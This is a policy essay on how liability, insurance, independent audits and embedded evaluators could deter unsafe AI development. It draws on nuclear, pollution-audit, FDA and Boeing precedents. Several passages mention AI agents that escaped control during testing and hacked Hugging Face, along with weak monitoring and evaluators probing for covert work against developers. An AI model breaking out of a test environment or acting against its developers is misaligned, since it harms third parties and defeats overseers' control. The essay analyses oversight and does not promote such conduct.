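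Shavell's analysis shows that negligence can hold up better than strict liability when assets run short. Take the developer from the earlier example that could do $4.9 billion of harm, whose chance of an accident is 1 divided by the number of millions it spends on precautions. Ideally it would spend $70 million. If it owns $2.5 billion and is certain to face a lawsuit, then under strict liability it chooses its spending, x, to minimise:

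x + 2,500/x

Under strict liability, the developer spends $50 million on precautions and expects to pay another $50 million in damages. Under negligence, it would owe nothing after spending $70 million on precautions. That is cheaper than the $100 million total, so it takes the right amount of care. But if the developer owned only $900 million, it would spend $30 million under either rule and risk the lawsuit, for a total expected cost of $60 million. In this example, negligence works as long as the developer's assets are worth at least a quarter of the harm it could do.

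The company in the game has assets of only 100, which is 2% of the harm it could cause. The choice of rule makes no difference, because only the prospect of losing more than 3,000 would deter it.

Weil's proposal to award punitive damages after smaller accidents would make liability a stronger deterrent for a company with limited assets. If going fast also had a 40% chance of causing a break-in that did 1 in harm, and courts took all 100 of the company's assets each time, its expected loss would be 40, enough to deter it. American courts are unlikely to award that much, because the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. If punitive damages were nine times compensation, the company would pay 10 in total for each break-in, and its expected loss would be 4.

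### What compulsory insurance can add

A law could instead require the company to insure itself for the full 5,000. An insurer that priced the policy at the expected harm would charge 50 if the company went fast and nothing if it was careful. Going fast would leave the company 20 worse off than being careful, so it would be careful, even though it could not pay for the accident on its own.

This works only if the insurer knows which choice the company has made. An insurer that can't tell has to charge every company the same premium, which gives them no reward for care. Going fast would then gain the company 30 instead of 29, because the insurer would bear even the small loss that the company would otherwise face. Haykel also considers no-fault compensation funds, which pay victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. Such a fund would also fail to reward care if every developer paid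 the same amount into it.

The insurer's inspections don't have to be perfect. If inspectors caught 80% of fast companies and wrongly accused 10% of careful ones, going fast would cost 35 more on average (70% of 50), which is still enough to deter a company that would gain 30. If inspectors wrongly accused 25% of careful companies, the difference would shrink to 27.5 and going fast would be profitable again.

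A bigger obstacle is that nobody sells that much insurance. Trout estimates that commercial insurers would cover at most $20 billion. In the game, the fair premium for 20 of cover is only 0.2, which would hardly affect the company's choice.

An insurer could also refuse to cover a careless company, which would put the company out of business where the law requires cover. But an insurer that stands to lose only 20 out of 5,000 has little reason to refuse, because it could charge a fast company 0.3, expect to pay out 0.2 and make a profit. To make insurers require enough care for the whole risk, legislators would have to write safety conditions into the mandate or find insurers with another reason to worry about the rest of the loss.

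### How the nuclear industry did it

American utilities in the 1950s were unwilling to build reactors if one accident could ruin them, and insurers would cover no more than $60 million. In the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, Congress required operators of large reactors to buy all the private insurance they could get. The government promised up to $500 million more, and the Act capped total liability for an accident at $560 million.

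From 1975, Congress replaced the government's promise to cover accident costs with funding from the nuclear industry. Each large reactor site now has $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the large reactors share the excess, paying up to about $166 million per reactor in yearly instalments. With about 95 reactors, this comes to roughly $16 billion in total. Liability is capped at that amount, though Congress has committed to considering further compensation if an accident costs more.

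The Act also makes it easier for victims to claim compensation. After a serious release of radiation, operators give up many of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove negligence. The operator's cover pays even if a designer or supplier was at fault, so victims don't have to work out whom to sue.

The insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after Three Mile Island. A worse accident could far exceed the cap. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster, including the clean-up and decommissioning, at 21.5 trillion yen, or nearly $190 billion at the time.

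The liability cap for nuclear operators amounts to a subsidy, because other people bear the risk above it. The economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated in 1990 that it was worth about $22 million a year per reactor. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected their method in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. These estimates differ by a factor of ten even though the industry had decades of operating records, so any premium for a catastrophic AI accident would be largely a guess.

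Utilities also learned from Three Mile Island how much an accident could cost them directly. The plant's owner had $300 million of property insurance for a clean-up that cost about $1 billion, and it had to buy replacement electricity. In 1980 utilities founded Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a *mutual* insurer, meaning one that its customers own. NEIL covers the utilities' own losses, such as the cost of replacement power, while the Price-Anderson system covers harm to the public.

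By then the utilities had also set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other utilities, visit and grade each plant about every two years. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the industry's chief executives, and NEIL takes them into account when it sets premiums. A low grade therefore costs a company money and embarrasses its chief executive in front of peers.

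The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because the utilities believed that another serious accident anywhere could end the industry. This gave INPO a reason to worry about losses that no insurer covered. But peer pressure alone could fail. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant in 1987 after learning that control-room operators had slept on duty. INPO then took its criticisms to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left.

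Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common measure of how well a nuclear plant runs, fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to less than one by 2000. The regulator also tightened its oversight over the same period, so nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to INPO or to insurance.

### The case for an AI mutual

Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, proposes a similar arrangement for AI. The law would require a few leading developers to insure against the catastrophic accidents that ordinary policies exclude, and would leave routine risks to the existing market. It would also encourage these developers to form one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual. They could not satisfy the requirement with a *pure captive*, an insurer that a company sets up to cover only itself, because the loss would stay within the company. Trout would combine the mandate with liability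 that doesn't depend on fault or that falls on the developer alone.

Trout judges insurance by whether insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard their cover creates. Insurers can leave part of each loss with the customer, charge riskier customers more, inspect them and refuse claims from those who broke the policy's terms. They can also fund safety research. A single insurer can do all this more easily than competing insurers can, since it won't lose customers to a rival with a cheaper policy and easier conditions. It would also recover more of the benefit of its research, which should ease the shortage of safety research caused by spillovers. Trout expects a broad mandate with shallow cover to do less good.

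AI developers differ from nuclear utilities in ways that weaken the comparison. Most utilities in 1980 had a regional monopoly and could recover many of their costs through regulated electricity prices, so helping another plant didn't lose them customers. AI developers compete for the same customers, and an inspector from one company would see the other's trade secrets. A mutual could hire independent inspectors instead, but the companies under inspection would still own it and might prefer lenient inspectors.

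There are also far fewer developers than reactors to share a loss. Five developers would each have to contribute more than $3 billion to match the nuclear industry's $16 billion, which the richest could afford. If the 3,000 that the game requires is read as billions of dollars, each would owe $600 billion.

The insurance market is far from covering AI deliberately. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout and colleagues, who include employees of insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic, report that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is "silent", meaning that cyber and general liability policies cover the risk without mentioning it or charging for it. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one business in five said it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. As insurers notice the risk,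 some have begun to exclude it, which leaves victims dependent on what the company at fault can pay.

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but these are a poor guide to AI. By early November 2026, the leading developers had disclosed no incident that caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion of damage, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The length of the tasks that agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, so even good records would soon be out of date. Many customers could also suffer losses at once, because three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Trout and colleagues would therefore base prices partly on tests of a customer's current system, much as cyber insurers can pay experts to try to break into a customer's network. They think cover in the billions is achievable by 2030 if insurers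 share data and standards. For extreme risks, they suggest a dedicated mutual insurer, bonds whose investors lose money after a disaster, and government support.

### What cyber insurance did to the evidence

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers will make AI safer, because cyber insurers had similar tools and often achieved little with them. Lawyers are part of the reason. Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people, including lawyers, insurers and investigators, for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). American law keeps some documents confidential if their purpose is to help a lawyer advise a client, so companies often have a lawyer hire the investigators after a breach. But in 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to give its investigators' report to customers who were suing the bank. Some lawyers now tell investigators to leave out their recommendations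 or to write no report at all.

Insurers often recommend or choose these lawyers because a damaging report could increase the cost of a claim. But the insurers then lose the information they need to prevent the next breach and price the next policy. Compulsory insurance could therefore give a developer's lawyers a stronger reason to keep quiet about incidents like those of 2026, even if the state hoped it would help insurers find out more.

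A mutual insurer owned by a few AI developers would gain more from learning what caused an incident than a cyber insurer with thousands of customers, because the same developers would keep paying for one another's mistakes. But it would still have to defend them in court, where an investigation's findings could be used against them. Legislators could bar investigators' conclusions from court while still admitting the facts they found, as in aviation. Nuclear insurers, unlike cyber insurers, also benefited from federal inspectors who worked full-time at the plants, which made it hard for a utility to hide a fault. Insurance looks more promising for AI as a supplement to legally required reporting and inspection than as a replacement for them.

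### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), Bonta claims that OpenAI broke the state's ban on unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, the Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about the safety of its testing. He also claims that unsafe development and testing made the company a public nuisance.

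Neither claim is for negligence, although the state makes arguments like those in a negligence case. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. For the nuisance claim, the state also argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. OpenAI could reply that developers learn what a model can do by testing its hacking skill, though this would justify the tests better than the weak monitoring.

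NPR reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation and discouraging employees from raising safety concerns. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri pointed to similar problems at other labs and told the Associated Press that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand what its models did, published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

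The state wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court treated each of the 80 losses of control that OpenAI reported as one violation, the two OpenAI defendants would owe about $400,000 between them. But the court could count violations very differently. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptively marketing pelvic mesh implants. The company had distributed misleading material so widely that the courts counted about 240,000 violations, at $1,250 each. OpenAI's statements about safety could therefore cost it much more than its agents' break-ins, which would give other developers a reason to promise less as well as to be careful.

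The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force the company to adopt monitoring systems and secure test environments. Such an order could change OpenAI's conduct more than the fines, because a court can keep punishing a company that disobeys. But it would bind only OpenAI, so its rivals could go on testing more cheaply.

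Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June over alleged harm to ChatGPT users. The suit includes claims of negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. Shareholders bear most of a fine on a company, while personal liability penalizes the person who makes the decisions. Personal liability adds little to the money available for victims, since even a very rich executive owns much less than the company does.

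### Bills in Congress and a withdrawn European directive

Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may not be strong enough. For instance, the main federal hacking statute targets people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and OpenAI could say that nobody there intended its agents to enter Hugging Face.

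Several bills would close that gap. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced one that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for outsiders to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

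*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls the SAFE AI Act's liability regime ambitious. The Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, a description that fits the attack on Hugging Face. The sponsors also promise civil penalties (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). If a developer could avoid paying by proving that it took reasonable care, victims would face many of the same arguments as in a negligence case. Even under a stricter clause, large losses would go unpaid unless the developer had the assets or insurance to cover them.

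Other proposals treat AI as a product. The AI LEAD Act of 2025 would let people sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings, and would stop developers from avoiding liability through their user agreements. A business using the AI could ask a court to drop it from the case if the developer is available and solvent, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*. This condition makes it less likely that a victim would have nobody able to pay. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of March 2026 would allow claims for negligence and strict liability, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). Such bills are better suited to harm from products already on sale, such as chatbots, than to harm from prototypes during testing.

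California nearly enacted an AI liability law in 2024. SB 1047 would have made developers liable only for mass casualties or damage above $500 million (Stein and Harris, 2025, *California Governor’s Report Sidesteps AI Liability*). It would therefore have covered the disasters developers are least able to pay for, but probably not the attack on Hugging Face. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills shifted from liability towards transparency after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

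The European Commission's AI liability directive, proposed in 2022, would have helped victims prove their cases by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases courts could also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output, unless the company showed otherwise. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A revised directive on defective products, which EU countries must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software and makes its producers strictly liable. But only individuals can claim under it, so it would not help a company in Hugging Face's position.

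### Whether the penalties are large enough

The table below assumes a 1% chance of an accident and certain punishment afterwards. The last column is 1% of the penalty, which is the largest gain the penalty could outweigh.

| Loss to the company after an accident | Amount | Largest gain it outweighs |
|---|---|---|
| California's penalty for 80 violations by two defendants | $400,000 | $4,000 |
| The maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 | $1 million | $10,000 |
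| A penalty as large as Johnson & Johnson's | $302 million | $3 million |
| The nuclear industry's total cover | About $16 billion | $160 million |
| The most that commercial insurers would cover, by Trout's estimate | $20 billion | $200 million |
| Everything the company in the game owns | $100 billion | $1 billion |
| The loss that would deter the company in the game | Over $3,000 billion | $30 billion |

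In the game, no penalty imposed after an accident comes close to stopping the race. To stop it, a legislature needs a charge or a rule that applies while a company is moving fast, and someone who can tell when a company is doing so.

Most decisions inside a developer involve much smaller sums. If pausing a suspicious test for a day cost $2 million and continuing it had a 1% chance of leading to a break-in, a penalty the size of Johnson & Johnson's would make the pause worthwhile, but only if the developer expected to be caught. With a one-in-three chance of discovery, the expected penalty would fall to about $1 million, and the developer would continue the test.

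## Deciding who chooses and pays the inspector

Outside inspectors can increase the chance that someone discovers what a developer did, but they have their own incentives. An inspector who relies on a company for future work has a reason to report favorable findings.

Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $50,000 a year from a client and hopes to keep that client for another five years. An unfavourable report has a 60% chance of ending the relationship, so it costs the auditor $150,000 on average. A falsely reassuring report has a 2% chance of being discovered, which would cost the auditor a licence worth $1 million, so it costs $20,000 on average. The auditor therefore makes more money by lying. If the chance of discovery rose to 20%, lying would cost $200,000 on average, and the auditor would make more by reporting honestly. The same would be true if the client could not dismiss the auditor,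 because an unfavourable report would no longer put the auditor's income at risk.

Reports can be biased towards good news even when nobody lies. Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore argued in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002) that auditors who work closely with a client tend to read ambiguous evidence in the client's favour without noticing.

The strength of these pressures depends largely on who selects, pays and can dismiss the inspector, whether the two sides negotiate the fee, whether anyone re-checks the work, and who decides what to publish. A team of economists working in India changed most of these terms at once and measured the effects.

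### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to get a yearly audit. Private firms audited the factories in the study. The auditors visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

The safeguards were strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for an inaccurate report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

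Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their sample was all 473 plants subject to these audits in two industrial regions. They put 233 plants, chosen at random, under new rules for 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

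1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

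The researchers also re-measured pollution at some of the plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that only 7% of plants there exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the re-measurements found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously low.

Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new rules reduced such false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from recruiting better auditors.

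Plants under the new rules responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was lower by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

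The evidence on honesty is stronger than the evidence on pollution. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference in emissions, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The researchers introduced the four parts together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution did jump when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had some effect of its own.

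Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system costs $1,300 per plant and brings $7,300 in benefits. They warn that the results might weaken over time, for example if the people doing the re-checks began to collude with the auditors. The regulator was convinced enough to issue guidelines in 2015 requiring random assignment, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

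### What carries over to AI

The same conflict of interest exists in other audit markets. In every one that Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. They also cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

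AI evaluators also have reason to stay on good terms with a developer because they can't see much without its permission. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", according to CalMatters. METR is a nonprofit that has generally not charged developers for its evaluations, so changing who pays would not remove this pressure. For an evaluator like METR, who can end its access matters more than who pays.

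The re-checks are harder to copy for AI evaluations. Two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers, but two good evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a model would deceive its developer. A bonus for agreeing with the second evaluator might reward the first for guessing what the second would write. Re-checks would work better for factual questions, such as whether a monitor covered every agent, how many alerts staff closed without action, or whether a test had internet access.

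Random assignment also needs enough inspectors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, whereas only a handful of groups can evaluate a frontier developer. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where it takes time to learn a client's business, as it would at an AI company. They add that reputation matters more in a market with few auditors, which should encourage honesty. But they also note that in very concentrated markets in the United States, reports have still been unreliable without regulatory oversight.

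Honest reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator acted on them. It had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants in the study at least once in the year before the study began. California can fine a developer for breaking SB 53, but its proposed power to shut down a dangerous model is not yet law. Honest audits might therefore change developers' conduct less than they changed the factories'.

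### Industry fees and drug-review deadlines

Regulators can also come to depend on the companies they inspect. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that help fund the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new medicines can go on sale. The fees now cover roughly two-thirds of the cost of the agency's work on drugs. A company pays whether or not the FDA approves its drug, and it can't choose its reviewer, so the arrangement avoids the worst features of the old system in Gujarat.

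The pressure on the FDA comes from the conditions attached to its fees. Congress renews the fees every five years, after the FDA and the industry negotiate goals that include deadlines for decisions. If the FDA kept missing those deadlines, it would have a harder time getting the fees renewed.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, found that the FDA's approvals bunched in the weeks just before its deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before their deadlines had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times. For example, if 2% of other drugs were withdrawn, about 10% of those approved close to the deadline would be. The estimate is very imprecise because few drugs are withdrawn, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 27.8.

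FDA officials replied in the same journal that the study had misclassified some drugs and that their own data showed no significant link. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected some errors but stood by the main finding, and in 2012 Carpenter and other colleagues found a similar pattern. Deadlines may not fully explain the pattern, because a drug with worrying trial results probably takes longer to review and so is more likely to reach its deadline.

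The industry's main defence of the fees is that patients get medicines sooner. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster reviews had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later found to be unsafe had caused the loss of at most about 56,000. If so, the fees did more good than harm, even though some decisions were rushed.

A state could fund AI inspectors by charging developers a compulsory fee, as the FDA does with drug companies, but keep the industry out of negotiations over how fast the inspectors work. It could also let inspectors extend a deadline for a stated reason, so that they don't have to choose between approving a difficult case and missing a target.

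### Boeing's staff and the 737 MAX

In June 2026 Dario Amodei proposed modelling AI regulation on agencies such as the FAA, the aviation regulator (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026, analysis of SB 813). The FAA has a good long-term safety record, but its approval of the Boeing 737 MAX shows how an agency can come to rely on the company it inspects.

The FAA has long allowed some of a manufacturer's employees to check designs on the agency's behalf, while the manufacturer still pays their salaries. It initially delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the company's delegation programme, and fewer than 50 FAA staff oversaw them.

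The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push its nose down in response to a single sensor. Faulty readings set it off repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in all.

An investigation by the House of Representatives' transportation committee, published in 2020, found that in a 2012 simulator test a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS came on by mistake, which the pilot considered catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no sign that any of them had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees in that role who responded perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

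Delegation doesn't explain the whole failure. Boeing gave the FAA incomplete information about MCAS, so the agency's own engineers might have missed the danger too. An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that delegation was sound and should be improved rather than abolished. The FAA's acting head had also told Congress in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do the delegated work itself.

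In December 2020, Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules. It gave the FAA the power to approve the individuals who act for the agency, and banned managers from interfering with them. An AI regulator with few experts might also have to accept tests by a developer's own staff. It could reduce the danger of company interference by approving those staff, letting them contact the agency directly, and stopping the company from removing them without the agency's consent.

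### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators used to test AI models mostly after they were finished, shortly before release. Apollo Research, a group that studies whether models covertly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Tests of finished models also reveal little about a company's own controls. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But the prototype involved in the attack was never meant for release, which supports the argument.

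The table compares the voluntary arrangements at the two companies with the state laws and proposals.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the inspector | Does the law require an inspection? | Who gets the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | No | The public, after narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI | No | The public, after redaction of confidential information |
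| Illinois's SB 315 | Normally the developer | Yes, every year from 2028 | The state in full, and the public in a redacted summary |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Normally the developer | Only if another state law does | The developer |
| California's November 2026 proposals | Possibly the state | Yes | Legislators still have to decide |

METR's access to Anthropic is the deepest of the voluntary arrangements. For an earlier review of the company's February 2026 risk report, METR relied on a version with five passages the public could not see, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff office space, company hardware and access to roughly the same systems as its own risk assessors. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level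 Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR can publicly disagree with a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

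Anthropic plans three levels of access for evaluators, and METR has the highest. Those at the middle level will see less but have similar rights to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks, is at the lowest level and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review. That may be a sensible way to build trust with a new partner, but it also gives SecureBio a reason to avoid annoying Anthropic.

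Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish all of its safety evidence and wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. It compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners or ask them to leave.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, the day California sued it. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will look for signs that models could covertly work against their developers. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models as they train,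 mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lets it place six people inside the company for four months. Mowshowitz quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

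Sam Altman promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access", but outside researchers thought OpenAI's programme fell well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

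The limits on conversation may matter more than the redactions. The Hugging Face warnings of late May and 27 June came from what particular teams had seen and decided. An evaluator who can talk only to approved employees might never meet anyone from those teams, and an employee with doubts is less likely to raise them if the company knows about the conversation.

The published terms are better than those the companies first wanted. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Amodei had called in September for evaluators to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Anthropic disputed that the account described all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. But in June,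 OpenAI's communications and legal teams required the right to approve an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top of the text.

### Illinois and California

A developer can end a voluntary arrangement whenever it wants. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of the largest developers. From 2028, auditors will check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, and the emergency management agency and the attorney general will get the full report, according to the National Law Review. Sending the report to the state makes it harder for a developer to hide a bad result. But the developer must arrange the audit and will normally choose and pay the auditor, as Gujarat's factories did. A developer could also pass the audit by writing an undemanding framework and following it.

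California has started by regulating the auditors instead. Governor Newsom signed two laws in September and ordered agencies to put them into effect faster, according to Random Lengths News. One of them, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. In the version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) analysed, auditors could have no financial interest in a client beyond the audit fee and could not take a job with the client for 12 months after an audit. That version also let anyone report an auditor's misconduct to the state.

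SB 813 sets up a commission to write standards for AI audits. The commission can also designate the most capable auditors as *independent verification organisations*, which assess whether a system goes well beyond the legal minimum. In the version the Assembly committee examined in July, two of the commission's seven seats were for businesses that develop or use AI, and the commission had to write procedures for suspending auditors who had conflicts of interest or misrepresented their findings. That version no longer included a provision that would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. The protection would have made a favourable certificate much more valuable and the auditor's independence more important.

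These rules closely resemble the safeguards that failed in Gujarat, where auditors also needed certification and could lose it. The only financial interest that AB 1405 allows is the audit fee, which was the source of the problem in Gujarat. The California laws could still work better if the commission regularly re-checks audits, because Gujarat's regulator had usually only filed the audit reports.

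In their November report, the experts whom Newsom consulted recommend that the state license auditors and revoke the licences of those who lack independence or expertise. They also suggest that the state consider assigning auditors to evaluations, so that developers no longer choose their own. CalMatters reports that the experts would add a surcharge to the fees that developers pay auditors, so they apparently expect developers to keep paying. Assignment would still help, particularly if the state also set the fee, because a developer could otherwise reward a lenient auditor by paying more.

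### What independence costs

A developer may cooperate less with an evaluator it did not choose. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer has 100 safety problems. An evaluator it trusts sees 80 but feels able to publish only 60% of them, so the public learns of 48. An outsider publishes everything it sees, but sees only 30. A state-appointed evaluator with a legal right to the same access as the trusted one would also see 80, and if it published 95% of them, the public would learn of 76. A state that takes over the choice of evaluator should therefore also give the evaluator a legal right to records and interviews. Without that right, the public could learn less than it does from the voluntary arrangements.

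Some secrecy is reasonable here, as it is for incident reports. Reuters reports that developers fear evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals. One measure under discussion in October would ban evaluators from working inside two developers at once. That would protect secrets, but it would also make an evaluator depend on a single developer and increase the soft pressure that Saurous described. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Clubic reports that METR keeps its Anthropic team's findings from its other researchers, which protects Anthropic's secrets while letting METR continue to work with OpenAI.

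The shortage of evaluators is harder to fix. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab", according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. His firm sells security services, and METR's team only has to assess certain risks, but he is right that six people will have to leave much unexamined. If they could read 300 documents a week and the company produced 3,000 relevant ones, they would have to choose which 10% to read, and would probably rely on the company's staff to tell them where to look.

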